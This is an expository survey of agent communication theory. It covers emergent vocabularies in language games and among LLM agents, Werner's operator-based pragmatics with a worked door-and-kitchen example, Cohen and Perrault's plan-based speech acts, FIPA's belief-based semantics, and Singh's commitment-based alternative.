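Unlike a fixed standard, this method lets agents choose definitions to suit the occasion and know which ones their partners have accepted. But they need a common language in which to state the definitions, and a few messages whose meaning is already fixed. Reed and colleagues accept this and try to keep the initial stock small. The method therefore lets agents choose among meanings they can all already express, so it would not help gf1 and rf, who have no common terms for what they see.

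### Building a vocabulary from nothing

In a language game, agents start without any shared words and develop them by repeated trial. *Design and Performance of Pre-Grammatical Language Games* (Van Looveren, 2005) describes the general procedure. A program picks a speaker and a hearer, who look at the same scene. The speaker chooses an object, finds a description that distinguishes it from the others and utters a word for that description. The hearer looks up what the word could mean and points to the object that fits best. The speaker then accepts or rejects the choice. Pointing lets the agents communicate outside the language. In the Talking Heads experiment, the best-known version, agents looked at geometric shapes through movable cameras.

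Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) adapted the game to language models in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*. They had in mind unexplored planets, where robots may find things that no human language has a word for. They tested it on computer-generated pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. Each agent consisted of a vision model, a private memory linking images to invented words, and a language model that chose which word to use. In each round, two agents received the same picture and each chose a word for it. The round succeeded if the words matched, and both agents then adjusted their confidence in the words they had used.

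In one trial with five agents and five pictures, the agents invented many competing words, and no round succeeded until the 35th. Most of the words then died out, and after round 165 there were no more failures. By round 200 the group had exactly one word for each picture. Larger groups took much longer. On average over 20 trials, two agents with three pictures needed 16 rounds to reach 95% consensus, while twenty agents with ten pictures needed 4,572. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues found that consensus G after T rounds closely follows an S-shaped curve:

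G(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T½)))

Here T½ is the round at which consensus reaches one half, and k is the steepness of the curve. Both depend on the number of agents and pictures. Consensus reaches 95% at round T = T½ + 2.94/k, so a team could estimate before a mission how many rounds its robots will need to reach that level.

The large figure covers 1,900 combinations of pair and picture, since twenty agents form 190 pairs and there were ten pictures. The group needed only about 2.4 rounds per combination, while two agents on their own needed about five rounds per picture. Words evidently spread through the group without every pair having to settle them separately.

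The game was easier than the robots' task would be, though. All the agents had the same vision model, so they too resembled gf1 and gf2. The hearer also received the picture with the word, so it never had to work out from the word alone which object the speaker meant. The robots would need words for that purpose.

### Coordinating without understanding

Two agents may not mean the same thing by a word even when the hearer acts on it correctly every time. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) puts a sender and a receiver in separate environments. The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver, who can't see the light, can open or close a switch. Each colour has one right switch position, and both agents gain a point if the receiver chooses it and lose a point otherwise. The agents don't know which position goes with which colour, and they take turns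 in the two roles.

Suppose red requires an open switch and green a closed one. Two agents, X and Y, may end up with these habits:

| Agent | Sends for red | Sends for green | On receiving "ba" | On receiving "di" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | ba | di | closes | opens |
| Y | di | ba | opens | closes |

All four possible exchanges succeed. When X sees red and sends "ba", Y opens the switch, and when Y sees red and sends "di", X opens the switch. But X uses "ba" for red, while Y uses it for green. If X received its own signal, it would do the wrong thing.

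Kondylidis and colleagues ran this game 1,000 times, and the pairs always learned to coordinate. In about 40% of the runs they came to use the signals in the same way, and in about another 40% in opposite ways. Opposite use became a problem when a third agent joined, because no signal for red would make both X and Y open the switch. Even after 10,000 more episodes, the average reward across all runs was only 0.80 out of a possible 1.

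When three agents learned together from the start, the sender and the receiver interpreted the signal alike in 98% of episodes, and a fourth agent could join without lasting difficulty. The interpretations matched because agents X and Z both had to make Y open the switch for red, so they needed the same signal. Z also had to use that signal to make X open the switch, so X had to respond correctly to its own word for red. This requires all three to interact. When two of them could not, opposite meanings were as common as before.

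In this extreme setting, the agents learn to send and to receive separately, and neither ever sees the other's situation. If X could watch both the light and the switch, it would soon notice that "ba" makes Y act differently from how X would. Kondylidis and colleagues chose the setting to represent partners who perceive the world very differently, such as people and robots. For such partners, introducing a newcomer is a better test of shared meaning than a long record of success.

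### Language models that already share a vocabulary

Agents built on language models don't have to invent words, because they learned a human vocabulary in training. *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025) argues that this makes agents seem to share meanings more reliably than they do. A model can express many different internal states in the same words, so a receiver can't recover the original state, and small errors may build up over a conversation. But any useful language uses the same word for different things, as "square" covers squares of every size. The lost detail matters only if it changes what the receiver does, so experiments on what agents do are more informative.

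Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game with tangrams, abstract shapes with no ordinary names. One agent described a shape and the other had to find it among twenty. The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for 42 pairs of people in an earlier study. People developed short names, such as "the batman", and towards the end used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90% as many. The agents averaged 59 tokens (words or pieces of words) per turn, compared with about 7 for people.

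Wang and colleagues tested whether the agents had agreed on terms during the game by combining turns from different pairs that described the same shape. About 98% of the agents' turns contained shared vocabulary, whether or not the two agents had played together. Among people, the odds of such overlap were nearly seven times higher in real pairs than in combined ones. The agents evidently used the same words because they were copies of one model. They had less reason than people to develop names, because long messages had no downside for them, and less opportunity, because they described each shape only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

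A shared vocabulary is also less useful if an agent can't tell how far its partner will rely on it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) tested language models with unfamiliar partners. The models tended to coordinate by matching what they observed to actions with related names. In games where this conflicted with the best-scoring plan, they did not consistently settle on either approach and did badly together. Claude Opus 4.5 followed the word associations in all six runs of one game but in only three of six runs of another.

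*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct remedy, testing agents on each word before relying on it. Suppose one agent tells another to flag "high-risk" cases. If the sender means any concern but the receiver looks only for severe ones, the system misses cases and neither agent notices. In the test, both agents see the same events and judge whether the term applies to each, does not apply, or is unclear. The procedure counts their contradictions and calculates an upper limit on the true contradiction rate. The term passes if this limit is below a threshold and the agents have given definite answers often enough. For important decisions, the agents then use only terms that have passed.

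If the agents never contradict each other in k comparisons, the upper limit on their rate of contradiction is z²/(k + z²), where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With a threshold of 5%, a term therefore needs at least 52 comparisons to pass, even if the agents never contradict each other. Agents' use of terms can change, so Schoenegger and colleagues repeat the test at intervals. In a simulation in which one agent's use of a term drifted, disagreement on the approved terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, then returned to about 2% after a new test removed the term.

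Schoenegger and colleagues also tried the method on two versions of a small language model, which they had trained on different examples of content moderation. Of six terms, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. Restricting the agents to these two reduced disagreement from 5.3% to 2.6%, but it also excluded "harmful", "misleading", "spam" and "escalate", which a moderation system can hardly do without. They suggest that the agent with fewer settled judgements on a failed term could adopt the other's usage and take the test again. They also point out that the method covers only single terms, so two agents may agree on "high" and on "risk" and still disagree about "high-risk".

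## How does a message change the agent that receives it?

Two agents can agree on the meaning of every word in a message without settling what the receiver should do with it. A listener who accepts "Sophie is in the kitchen" has to change its beliefs, and one who accepts "Open the door" has to change its plans. Werner's pragmatics describes these changes mathematically by treating the meaning of a sentence as an operation on the listener's mental state, much as "add three" is an operation on a number.

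One could instead explain meaning by the conditions for using a sentence properly. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas suggested extending truth conditions in this way, so that a statement of intention, for example, must be sincere. Werner objects that such conditions don't distinguish sentences with different meanings. "I will go to the market tomorrow" and "I am going to fly a kite" may be equally sincere, and a commander may have as much authority to order "Attack!" as "Retreat!". The two orders differ in their intended effect on the troops' plans.

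### Information, intentions and values

Werner represents an agent's mental state by three components:

R = (I, S, V)

I is the agent's information about the world, S is its intentions and V is its evaluations. V may be a function that gives each outcome a number, or a set of wants. The state can also include the agent's picture of another agent's state.

The set I contains possible histories, each a complete account of how the world may have developed up to now. The agent knows whatever is true in all of them, so learning something means removing histories. In an example from Werner's 2025 essay, Mary knows that Joe holds the queen of hearts and either the king of hearts or the jack of spades. When she hears that he has the king, only one possibility remains.

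A set of histories handles negation more easily than a list of facts. Werner considers situation semantics, a theory from the 1980s that takes the meaning of a sentence to be the situation it describes. This works for "Bill is sitting on a horse". But Bill can fail to sit on a horse in countless situations, so "Bill is not sitting on a horse" has no single situation as its meaning. With a set of histories, the listener removes those in which Bill is on a horse. The disadvantage is that each independent yes-or-no fact doubles the number of histories, so twenty such facts give more than a million. A working program would need a more compact representation, which Werner leaves to its designer.

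S is a set of strategies. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every state of information the agent might be in. If S contains several strategies, the agent has only a partial plan and will fill in the rest later. Each strategy allows certain histories, and in Werner's terms it *forces* a result if the result occurs in all of them.

Every agent A has an operator Prag_A(α) for each sentence α. It turns A's present state into a new one:

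Prag_A(α)(R_A) = R′_A

### Removing histories and plans

Werner uses "Sophie is in the kitchen" and "Open the door" as examples, but doesn't list the histories and plans they affect. Small sets are enough to show how the operators work. Suppose Dany, the listener in his essay, doesn't know whether the door is open or whether Sophie is in the kitchen or the hall. Her information then consists of four histories:

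I = {open & kitchen, open & hall, shut & kitchen, shut & hall}

If she accepts "Sophie is in the kitchen", the operator removes the two histories with Sophie in the hall:

Prag("Sophie is in the kitchen")(I) = {open & kitchen, shut & kitchen}

Dany still doesn't know about the door, and her plans have not changed.

For the order, suppose instead that Dany can see that the door is shut but has not heard where Sophie is. Her intentions leave three plans open:

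- *Always*: open the door, wherever Sophie is.
- *Conditional*: look into the kitchen, and open the door only if Sophie is there.
- *Never*: leave the door shut.

"Open the door" removes every plan that does not guarantee that the door opens. That rules out *never* and also *conditional*, which leaves the door shut if Sophie is in the hall, so only *always* remains.

An assertion can affect what Dany does without changing S. If she had already chosen *conditional*, being told that Sophie is in the kitchen would lead her to open the door, even though nobody had asked her to.

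Werner builds the operators for longer sentences from those for their parts:

Prag(α and β)(I) = Prag(α)(I) ∩ Prag(β)(I)

Prag(α or β)(I) = Prag(α)(I) ∪ Prag(β)(I)

Prag(not α)(I) = I − Prag(α)(I)

For "and", the listener keeps the histories that survive both parts (∩). For "or", it keeps those that survive at least one (∪). For "not α", it removes the histories that α would have kept. If Dany starts with all four histories, "Sophie is in the kitchen or the door is open" removes only *shut & hall*, and "Sophie is not in the kitchen" leaves the two histories with Sophie in the hall.

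### Orders with "not" and "or"

Werner gives the same three clauses for S, with sets of plans in place of sets of histories. He doesn't apply them to an example like Dany's, so the results that follow are not his. They come directly from his definitions, though, and two of them are clearly wrong.

Under the clause for "not", Dany removes whatever "Open the door" would have kept. "Do not open the door" therefore removes *always* and leaves *conditional* and *never*. But the order should leave only *never*, because if Dany follows *conditional* and finds Sophie in the kitchen, she opens the door and disobeys.

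The clause keeps plans that do not guarantee an open door, when it should keep plans that guarantee a shut one. Searle and Vanderveken (1985), in *Foundations of Illocutionary Logic*, distinguish "I promise not to come" from "I do not promise to come". Forbidding Dany to open the door likewise differs from declining to order her to open it. Werner's clause fits neither case. A prohibition would rule out *conditional*, which the clause keeps. If the speaker merely declined to give the order, Dany could still choose *always*, which the clause removes.

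"Or" causes a similar problem. Suppose the room also has a window, and one of Dany's plans is to open the door if Sophie is in the kitchen and the window if she is not. This plan is certain to satisfy "Open the door or the window". But it does not guarantee that the door will open, because Sophie may be in the hall, or that the window will, because she may be in the kitchen. The plan is in neither of the sets that the clause combines, so the order removes it.

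Both errors arise because a plan allows several histories. The door either opens or stays shut in any one history, but a plan may allow either outcome. The clause for "and" does not have this problem, because a plan that forces each of two results also forces both together.

The other two clauses are easy to repair with the method Werner uses for "and then". An order to do one thing and then another keeps a plan if the two events happen in that order in every history the plan allows. Similarly, "Do not open the door" should keep a plan if the door stays shut in every history the plan allows, and "Open the door or the window" should keep a plan if at least one of them opens in every such history. Dany is then left with *never* in the first case and can keep her mixed plan in the second.

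### Contradictions and changes of mind

Conflicting messages pose a harder problem. If Dany has accepted that Sophie is in the kitchen and then accepts "Sophie is in the hall", no history is left. Werner's 2025 essay defines an information set as nonempty, so the result is not a possible state of information. Allowing the empty set would not help. An agent knows whatever is true in all its histories, and everything is trivially true of every member of an empty set, so Dany would count as knowing everything. To handle a correction, she needs a rule for giving up earlier beliefs, which the clauses don't provide.

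They also make the order of messages irrelevant. Each operator keeps only the histories or plans that meet a fixed condition, so two operators leave the same ones in either order. This is harmless when Dany hears that Sophie is in the kitchen and that the door is shut. But "Open the door" followed by "Leave it shut" normally means that the door should stay shut, and the reverse order normally means that it should be opened. With the clause for "not" corrected, both orders leave Dany with no plans.

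Changes of mind are a problem even without a contradiction, because the operators can only remove plans. Once Dany has accepted "Open the door", no later message can release her. "Never mind about the door" would have to restore the plans *conditional* and *never*, which her acceptance removed.

Werner's full theory partly restores the importance of sequence. In the 1988 paper, each sentence has two further operators: one records that somebody has just said it, and the other moves the time on. Dany's histories then include which order came first, so she has the information she needs to follow the latest one. But she still has no rule requiring her to do so, and no way to bring back the plans she has removed.

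The order in which messages arrive could also matter if an agent's information affects which plans a command removes. The 2025 essay defines the set of histories that a strategy allows *given* certain information. Suppose "Open the door" removed only plans that might fail given what Dany knows. If she had already heard that Sophie was in the kitchen, *conditional* would be certain to succeed and would survive the command. If she heard the command first, *conditional* would be removed. In 1988 Werner tests a plan against all the histories it allows, so the command removes *conditional* in both cases. This rule is safer if Dany's information might be wrong.

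### Understanding a message without accepting it

Dany can fully understand both messages even if she refuses to open the door or does not believe what she hears about Sophie. This suggests an objection to Werner's whole approach. Searle and Vanderveken separate understanding an utterance from its further effects, such as convincing or annoying the listener. A convention can make certain words count as a statement, but it cannot guarantee that the statement convinces anyone, which is why nobody says "I hereby persuade you". On this view, a change in Dany's beliefs or plans is a further effect of the message and not part of its meaning.

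For Werner, the meaning of a message is its effect on an ideal listener who accepts it. He compares this with Chomsky's distinction between knowing a language and using it. An agent has hypothetical states, HI and HS, alongside its actual ones. It first works out what the message would do in the hypothetical states, and makes the result part of its actual state only if it accepts the message. If a stranger tells Dany to open the door, HS contains only *always*, while S still contains all three plans. She has understood the order because she knows which plans it would rule out.

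This is a good answer because a convention can define what obeying would consist of, even though it cannot make Dany obey. The hypothetical state also gives her some protection against contradictions, since she can reject a message that would leave HI empty. But if she always did so, she would keep whatever she heard first, even from an unreliable speaker. Werner leaves open how an agent should decide whether to accept a message.

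He does describe what an agent learns from a message in different cases. If Dany hears, understands and accepts an assertion, she adds its content to her information, along with the fact that somebody said it and that time has passed. If she hears it but doesn't understand or accept it, she records only that somebody said it and that time has passed. If she can't make out the words, she records only that time has passed. Her actual information is therefore the same whether she rejects an assertion or fails to understand it, and only the hypothetical state differs.

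The effect also depends on who is listening. Werner writes that Prag_A(α) and Prag_B(α) may differ for the same sentence, which is how he accounts for misunderstanding. Two agents can agree on what "It is cold in here" describes, but one adds it to its information while the other starts planning to shut a window. Effects can also differ without a misunderstanding. When a judge says "I find you guilty", the police and the parole board have to change their plans in different ways because they have different jobs, so Werner makes the operator depend on the listener's role too.

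### Force as the part of the state that changes

Werner defines force by the part of the listener's state that a message is meant to change, so different kinds of message have different targets:

| Kind of message | Example | What changes in a listener who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion | "Jon opened the door" | Its information |
| Command or request | "Open the door" | Its own intentions |
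| Statement of intention | "I will open the door" | Its picture of the speaker's intentions |
| Statement of value | "I like that" | Its picture of the speaker's values |

A statement of intention also changes the speaker, who is now committed to strategies that force the door to open. Some messages change several things at once. "You're fired" gives both people new information, changes their plans and affects everyone else involved in the employment, such as whoever pays the wages.

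In 1988 Werner defined force as the set of parts that the speech act is to change. Taken literally, this includes information in the force of every message, because even a command informs the receiver that somebody gave it. The 2025 essay corrects this by defining force as the *dominant* part to be changed. For a command, the dominant part is the intentions, and information is a secondary focus.

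Werner offers this definition as a replacement for Searle's. He complains that the "point" of a speech act only names its class. The best reply is that Searle chose the point as the basis for his classes, so the two should match closely, and that he uses other features to distinguish acts within a class. One such feature is the relative status of speaker and hearer. If a general asks a private to clean the room, it is probably an order, but if the private asks the general, it is probably a suggestion or a request.

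Searle and Vanderveken develop this into a list of seven components. Two acts have the same force only if they agree in all of them:

1. The point, such as trying to get someone to do something.
2. The strength of the point. Insisting is stronger than requesting.
3. The way of achieving it. A command has to invoke the speaker's authority.
4. Restrictions on the content. A prediction has to be about the future.
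5. Conditions that the speaker takes for granted, for example that the listener is able to do what the speaker asks.
6. The psychological state that the speaker expresses, such as a belief or a want.
7. The strength of that state. Someone who begs expresses a stronger desire than someone who merely requests.

An order, a request and a plea share an illocutionary point but differ in other components of force. Under Werner's definition, all three have the same force because each is mainly meant to change the listener's intentions. He remarks that the operator depends on roles, which could help distinguish an order from a request, but his definition of force does not include roles.

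Werner is right, though, that the theory leaves the point itself undefined. Direction of fit only partly fills this gap. It clearly separates requests from reports, as Anscombe's example of the shopper and the detective shows, but it doesn't help much with acts such as "I like your coat", to which Searle assigns a "null" direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Speech Acts* makes a similar criticism, that it is hard to see what a "null" direction explains that having no direction would not.

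Werner's definition therefore works better as an account of point than of force. A programmer can tell from it which part of an agent a message should change, but can't tell this from the description "trying to get someone to do something". The definition also separates requests from promises, which have the same direction of fit, because a request is meant to change the listener's plans and a promise commits the speaker. But distinguishing between an order, a request and a plea still requires something like the other six components.

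### Planning what to say

Werner's operators describe what happens once a message has arrived, but not why an agent would send it. Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, start from the sender and treat speech acts like physical actions in a planning program. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before an agent can perform it, and effects, which hold afterwards. For example, to move from one place to another, an agent must be at the starting place and want to move. The effect is that it is at the destination.

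Suppose the program wants John to be outside the room. It works backwards from this goal:

1. John will be outside if he moves there. He is in the room, so he is able to, but he does not yet want to.
2. He will want to move if he believes that the program wants him to and that he can.
3. He will believe that the program wants him to move if it makes a request.

The program therefore makes the request. If it had believed that John already wanted to leave, it would have stopped at the first step. Searle included a condition that a request is defective if the listener is obviously going to do the thing anyway. Cohen and Perrault don't need a special rule for this, because it follows from sensible planning.

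The request itself only makes John believe that the program wants him to move. A separate step, CAUSE-TO-WANT, takes him from this belief to wanting to move, so he can still refuse, just as the hypothetical state lets Dany refuse. INFORM likewise only makes the listener believe that the speaker believes something, and a separate step, CONVINCE, makes the listener believe it too. INFORM also has a precondition on the speaker's beliefs, as `inform` does in FIPA's language.

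Cohen and Perrault admit that both intermediate steps are much too simple. Under their definition of CONVINCE, a listener comes to believe something just by thinking that the speaker believes it. A program could therefore lie to John, hear him accept the lie, and then come to believe it because John does.

The theory is more successful at combining speech acts. A question is a request that the listener inform the speaker of something. But a program planning to ask Joe where Mary is can't include the step "Joe informs me that Mary is in the kitchen", because it would already have to know the answer. Cohen and Perrault add a version of INFORM that only requires the program to believe that there is some place where Joe thinks Mary is. Another version, for yes-or-no questions, requires it to believe that Joe knows whether something is true.

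Requests that go through a third person exposed another fault. To plan "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is", the program first had to know that John, who would pass on the request, already believed that Tom knew. People don't need to know this. The program did because the preconditions referred to the beliefs of the speaker, in this case John. Cohen and Perrault removed these references. They also let a listener infer from a request that the speaker thinks its preconditions hold, so John can learn from the request that Tom probably knows where the key is. A program by Cohen could construct most of the plans in the paper.

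Werner complains that this theory gives its account of meaning only implicitly, in the lists of effects, and has no theory of intention. Cohen and Perrault acknowledge that they have no formal semantics for WANT. Werner tries to fill that gap with S. Dany intends to open the door if every strategy in S forces the door to open. But Werner's operators have no preconditions, and the 1988 paper has no clause for questions. The theories are partly complementary, because a sender could use Werner's operators to predict how its message would change a listener who accepts it.

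Werner's theory and Cohen and Perrault's differ on what a request does first. In Werner's theory, "Open the door" acts directly on a willing listener's intentions. In Cohen and Perrault's, it tells the listener what the speaker wants, and any change of plan follows from that. Cohen and Perrault's account helps to explain why "I want you to open the door" often has the same result as "Open the door". For Werner, the two sentences change different parts of the listener's state, so he needs a further inference to explain how a statement about the speaker's wants gets the door opened. Still, the two sentences are not equivalent. Cohen and Perrault note that someone who says "I want you to do X" can later insist on having merely stated a wish, which is much harder after an outright request.

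In *Speech Acts and Rationality*, Cohen and Levesque derive the properties of requests from general principles about beliefs, goals and actions. They start from the assumption that an imperative sentence expresses a goal of the speaker. The listener can then reason from that goal to an action without classifying the sentence as a request. Earlier language systems always identified the type of speech act before responding, but Cohen and Levesque argue that this step was unnecessary.

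The choice between the two routes depends on the agent. Werner wanted a theory that would also cover animals and simple robots, which may not reason about anybody's goals. Such a robot needs a signal that changes its plans directly. The indirect route is more useful to an agent that has to decide whether to help a stranger, because the agent learns what the speaker wants before committing to anything.

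## Can anyone check that an agent means what it says?

Robot A tells robot B that panel 7 is loose. Some agent designers take this to mean that A believes the panel is loose and wants B to believe it too. Others take it to mean that A is now answerable to B for the truth of the report, whatever A believes. B can push the panel to see whether it moves, but it can't inspect A's beliefs, so how much B can check depends on the definition.

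### Meaning as belief and intention

Cohen and Perrault's planning theory already required a speaker to believe what it told others. Cohen and Levesque later built similar conditions into a logic of belief and action, and researchers at France Télécom used a closely related logic to define an agent language, ARCOL. Sadek, Bretier and Panaget, in *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals*, submitted ARCOL as a possible standard. It was part of ARTIMIS, a system that they demonstrated on a telephone directory of voice services. FIPA adopted the approach, and its standard of 2002 defines the act in which agent i informs agent j of φ by two lines:

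FP: B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)

RE: B_j φ

FP stands for the feasibility preconditions, which must hold before i can perform the act. RE is the rational effect, the result i intends the act to have. B_i φ means that i believes φ. Bif_j φ means that j believes either φ or its negation, and Uif_j φ means that j is uncertain but thinks one of the two more likely. So A may inform B that panel 7 is loose if A believes this and does not think that B already has an opinion on it, even a tentative one. The intended result is that B believes the panel is loose.

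The condition on B's opinion separates `inform` from two related acts. If A thinks B already suspects the panel is loose, it should use `confirm`. If A thinks B believes or suspects the panel is firm, it should use `disconfirm` to reject that. Sadek and colleagues chose the conditions so that at most one of the three acts fits any situation, and a planning agent never has to choose between them.

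FIPA adds five general properties of rational agents. With these a designer can derive both why A sends the report and what B may conclude from it:

1. An agent that intends a result intends to perform one of the acts that it knows to have this result, unless it has a reason not to. A wants B to believe that panel 7 is loose, so it plans to inform B.
2. An agent that intends an act believes that the act is feasible or sets out to establish this. A therefore checks the preconditions.
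3. An agent that intends an act also intends its rational effect. A can't send the report while being indifferent to whether B believes it.
4. An agent that observes an act concludes that the sender intends the rational effect. B now believes that A wants it to believe the report.
5. An agent that observes an act may also conclude that its lasting preconditions hold. B now believes that A believes the panel is loose.

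B does not yet believe that the panel is loose. Whether it comes to believe this depends on how much it trusts A to be sincere and reliable, which the definition leaves to B.

FIPA builds its other acts from `inform`, `request`, `confirm` and `disconfirm`. For example, an agent agrees to a request by informing the other agent that it intends to carry it out. It keeps that intention until it thinks that it has reached the goal or can't reach it. But the agent is committed only to itself. If agent B agrees to agent A's request to fetch a bolt and then drops the plan, A has no claim against B under FIPA's definition.

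Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, derive more from Cohen and Levesque's logic by treating agents as members of a team. When agent A requests a bolt from agent B and B confirms, they acquire a joint goal. If B then finds the store empty, it may give up fetching the bolt but must still try to let A know. The designer doesn't have to write a separate rule for reporting failure, because the duty follows from the definition of a joint goal. If B refuses the request, A is free of its own obligations towards B.

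Smith and Cohen also prove that if both agents know that A has asserted p, then A believed p when it spoke. By definition, the assertion makes public that A wanted B to believe that A believed p. Smith and Cohen assume that agents are sincere, meaning that an agent which wants another to believe something wants the other to *know* it. Nobody can know a falsehood, so A wanted it to be true that A believed p. A is aware of its own beliefs, so it could aim at this only if it did believe p.

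This proof depends mostly on the sincerity assumption. Smith and Cohen point out that one can model situations without it, but then the proof shows only what A wanted B to think. The assumption was reasonable for ARTIMIS. The system was designed to be helpful to its callers, and its inference engine worked directly on formulas for beliefs and intentions, so Sadek and colleagues could guarantee that it followed the definitions.

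### Singh's objection

Agents in an electronic market have different owners and often compete. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argues that definitions based on beliefs and intentions are useless there, as he had argued at length in 1998. When communication breaks down, a standard should make it possible to find out which agent departed from it, but nobody outside the agent can do so if the standard refers to private states.

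Access to the program may not help either. Suppose an inspector counts an agent as believing that it is raining only if its program has a list called "beliefs" that contains "raining". Most practical agents have no such list, and two agents with identical lists may act differently because the rest of their programs differ. But without a criterion of this kind, a designer can attribute any belief to an agent and declare that it complies. B's designer therefore can't rely on the definition of `inform` when A comes from another manufacturer, even if both designers have read the same standard.

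Singh adds that communication is public, unlike beliefs. Someone who raises a hand at an auction has made a bid, even without intending to. Someone who presses "submit" in an online shop has authorised the charge.

FIPA's conditions also exclude some ordinary messages. At the end of a negotiation, a seller may want to say "Okay, so the price is $5" to put the result on record, but it can't use `inform` because it believes the buyer already knows the price. McBurney and Parsons notice the same problem with authentication, where an agent proves its identity by giving information the other side already has.

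In practice, programmers seem to have ignored the conditions. Chopra, Artikis and colleagues (2011) report in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that JADE, a widely known framework for building agents, provides FIPA's message types but does not implement their semantics. The nine researchers agree that the meaning of messages between independent agents needs a social basis, and that FIPA's semantics is unsuitable for such agents. Several of them, including Singh, had developed the social approach themselves, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

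### Checking the program

Singh's argument leaves open whether someone who has the program could check it against a better definition of belief. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, defines the task as determining whether a given program respects a language's semantics whenever it uses the language. He agrees that nobody knows how to attribute the beliefs and intentions in FIPA's semantics to arbitrary programs, so he replaces belief with a notion of knowledge that refers only to states of the program.

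Suppose A's program sends its report only after the sensor has set a variable w to 1. A's local state consists of the point its program has reached and the values of the program's variables. A knows that the panel is loose if the panel is loose whenever A is in that same local state. To verify A, one has to prove that, in every possible run of the system, A knows the panel is loose whenever it sends the report. A passes if w becomes 1 only when the panel is loose. If the sensor can also set w to 1 for a firm panel, A fails, because in some run it sends the report without knowing that the panel is loose.

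Wooldridge's condition is stricter than FIPA's, because an honest robot with an imperfect sensor doesn't satisfy it. The proof also needs a model of the whole system, including the other agents' programs and, in this example, the wall. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) automate such checks in *Model Checking for ACL Compliance Verification* using model checking, a method of verifying systems with a finite number of states. They apply it to agents written in a version of MABLE, a programming language that gives agents explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Such methods are useful to a company that owns all the robots on a site, but not to B's owner if the manufacturer of A keeps A's code secret.

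McBurney and Parsons doubt that inspection can ever settle what an agent means, since a clever enough agent can insincerely simulate any internal state the inspector requires. For example, A could keep "panel 7 is loose" in its list of beliefs but plan its actions from a different list. This is a serious problem for any test that looks for a particular entry. It matters less for Wooldridge's test, which a false report fails whatever the program contains. But the inspector still has to make sure that A is running the program he examined.

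### Commitments in place of beliefs

Singh's alternative is to define a message by the social commitments it creates. A social commitment is a publicly recorded obligation of one agent, the debtor, to another, the creditor. Habermas had argued that a speaker implicitly claims that what he says is true, that he is sincere and that he is justified in saying it. Singh turns each claim into a commitment. If A informs B that p, the result is:

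| Claim | Commitment | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | C(A, B, p) | A is answerable to B for p being true |
| Subjective | C(A, B, A believes p) | A is answerable to B for being sincere |
| Practical | C(A, G, A's informing B of p implies p) | A is answerable to the group G for having reason to know p |

The group G is the system in which both agents take part, and its rules determine what happens when an agent breaks a commitment.

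Requests fit this scheme less well. Singh's formula for a request commits the *receiver* to doing what the sender asks. Read literally, it would let the sender oblige the receiver merely by asking. Singh explains more carefully that the sender expects the receiver to commit itself, and that the receiver generally has to accept first, unless it already has a duty to serve the sender.

A purchase shows how a commitment develops over time. Chopra and colleagues define a commitment as conditional, so that the debtor must bring about one thing if another happens. Suppose a supplier, S, sells bolts to robot A:

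1. On Monday, S offers ten bolts for £5, with delivery by Friday. This creates the commitment C(S, A, A pays, S delivers by Friday). S doesn't have to deliver anything yet.
2. On Tuesday, A pays. The condition now holds, and S owes A the bolts.
3. On Thursday, the bolts arrive. S has discharged its commitment.

If Friday passes without a delivery, S has violated the commitment. Anyone with the messages, the record of the payment and evidence that no bolts arrived can establish this without knowing what S believed or intended. A further commitment may then apply, such as one requiring S to return the money.

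Without a deadline, A can never prove that S broke a promise to deliver the bolts, because they may still come tomorrow. Singh's formula for a promise sets no deadline. It requires only that p hold at some time in the actual future. Nicoletta Fornara and Marco Colombetti, contributors to *Research Directions in Agent Communication*, avoid this problem by giving the content of a commitment a fixed interval within which it becomes true or false.

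Even if commitments are public in principle, agents need a way to arrive at the same record of them, because messages take time to arrive. If S withdraws its offer just as A accepts it, A may conclude that S owes it the bolts while S concludes that it owes nothing. Each has reasoned correctly from the messages it has seen. Amit Chopra raises this problem in the same collection and has worked out rules for creating and changing commitments that are meant to prevent such disagreements.

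### What commitments leave out

The definition of S's commitment doesn't cover why S made the offer or whether S will keep its word. Frank Dignum objects, in the same collection, that researchers have not properly defined the relation between an agent's commitments and its behaviour. He suspects that they have only moved the problem to the institutions that will be needed to make agents honour their commitments. Chopra replies that a commitment only needs to settle what counts as a failure. S's design determines whether S delivers, and an institution must know that S has failed before it can punish S.

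Chopra's reply is convincing about the language, but someone still has to program S to decide which offers to make, and beliefs and intentions remain useful for that. Jamal Bentahar makes this point and wants theories of communication to include such decisions. Singh answers that a language should support an agent's private reasoning without prescribing it, because KQML and FIPA's language went wrong by mixing the two. Bentahar also observes that a clean record of commitments does not prove good conduct, since an agent may fulfil every commitment by forbidden means.

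Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis question whether an assertion creates an obligation. Someone who says that meat "ought to be ready" after an hour and a half of roasting is not placing an obligation on the meat. They hold that an assertion "ought" to be true in the sense that, under ideal conditions, it reliably indicates how things are. Singh responds by separating practical commitments, which are commitments to bring something about, from dialectical ones, by which a speaker stakes a claim. This removes the suggestion that A has promised to loosen panel 7, but it leaves open what A must do if someone disputes the claim.

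In *An Argumentation-based Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Amgoud, Maudet and Parsons ask whether an agent that commits itself to the truth of p must be able to justify p or defend it against attack, or need only be sincere. They also complain that commitments require extra machinery in the agent and that existing theories are too abstract to implement. *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language based on Social Attitudes* describes commitments as fully verifiable but not yet well enough formalised or understood.

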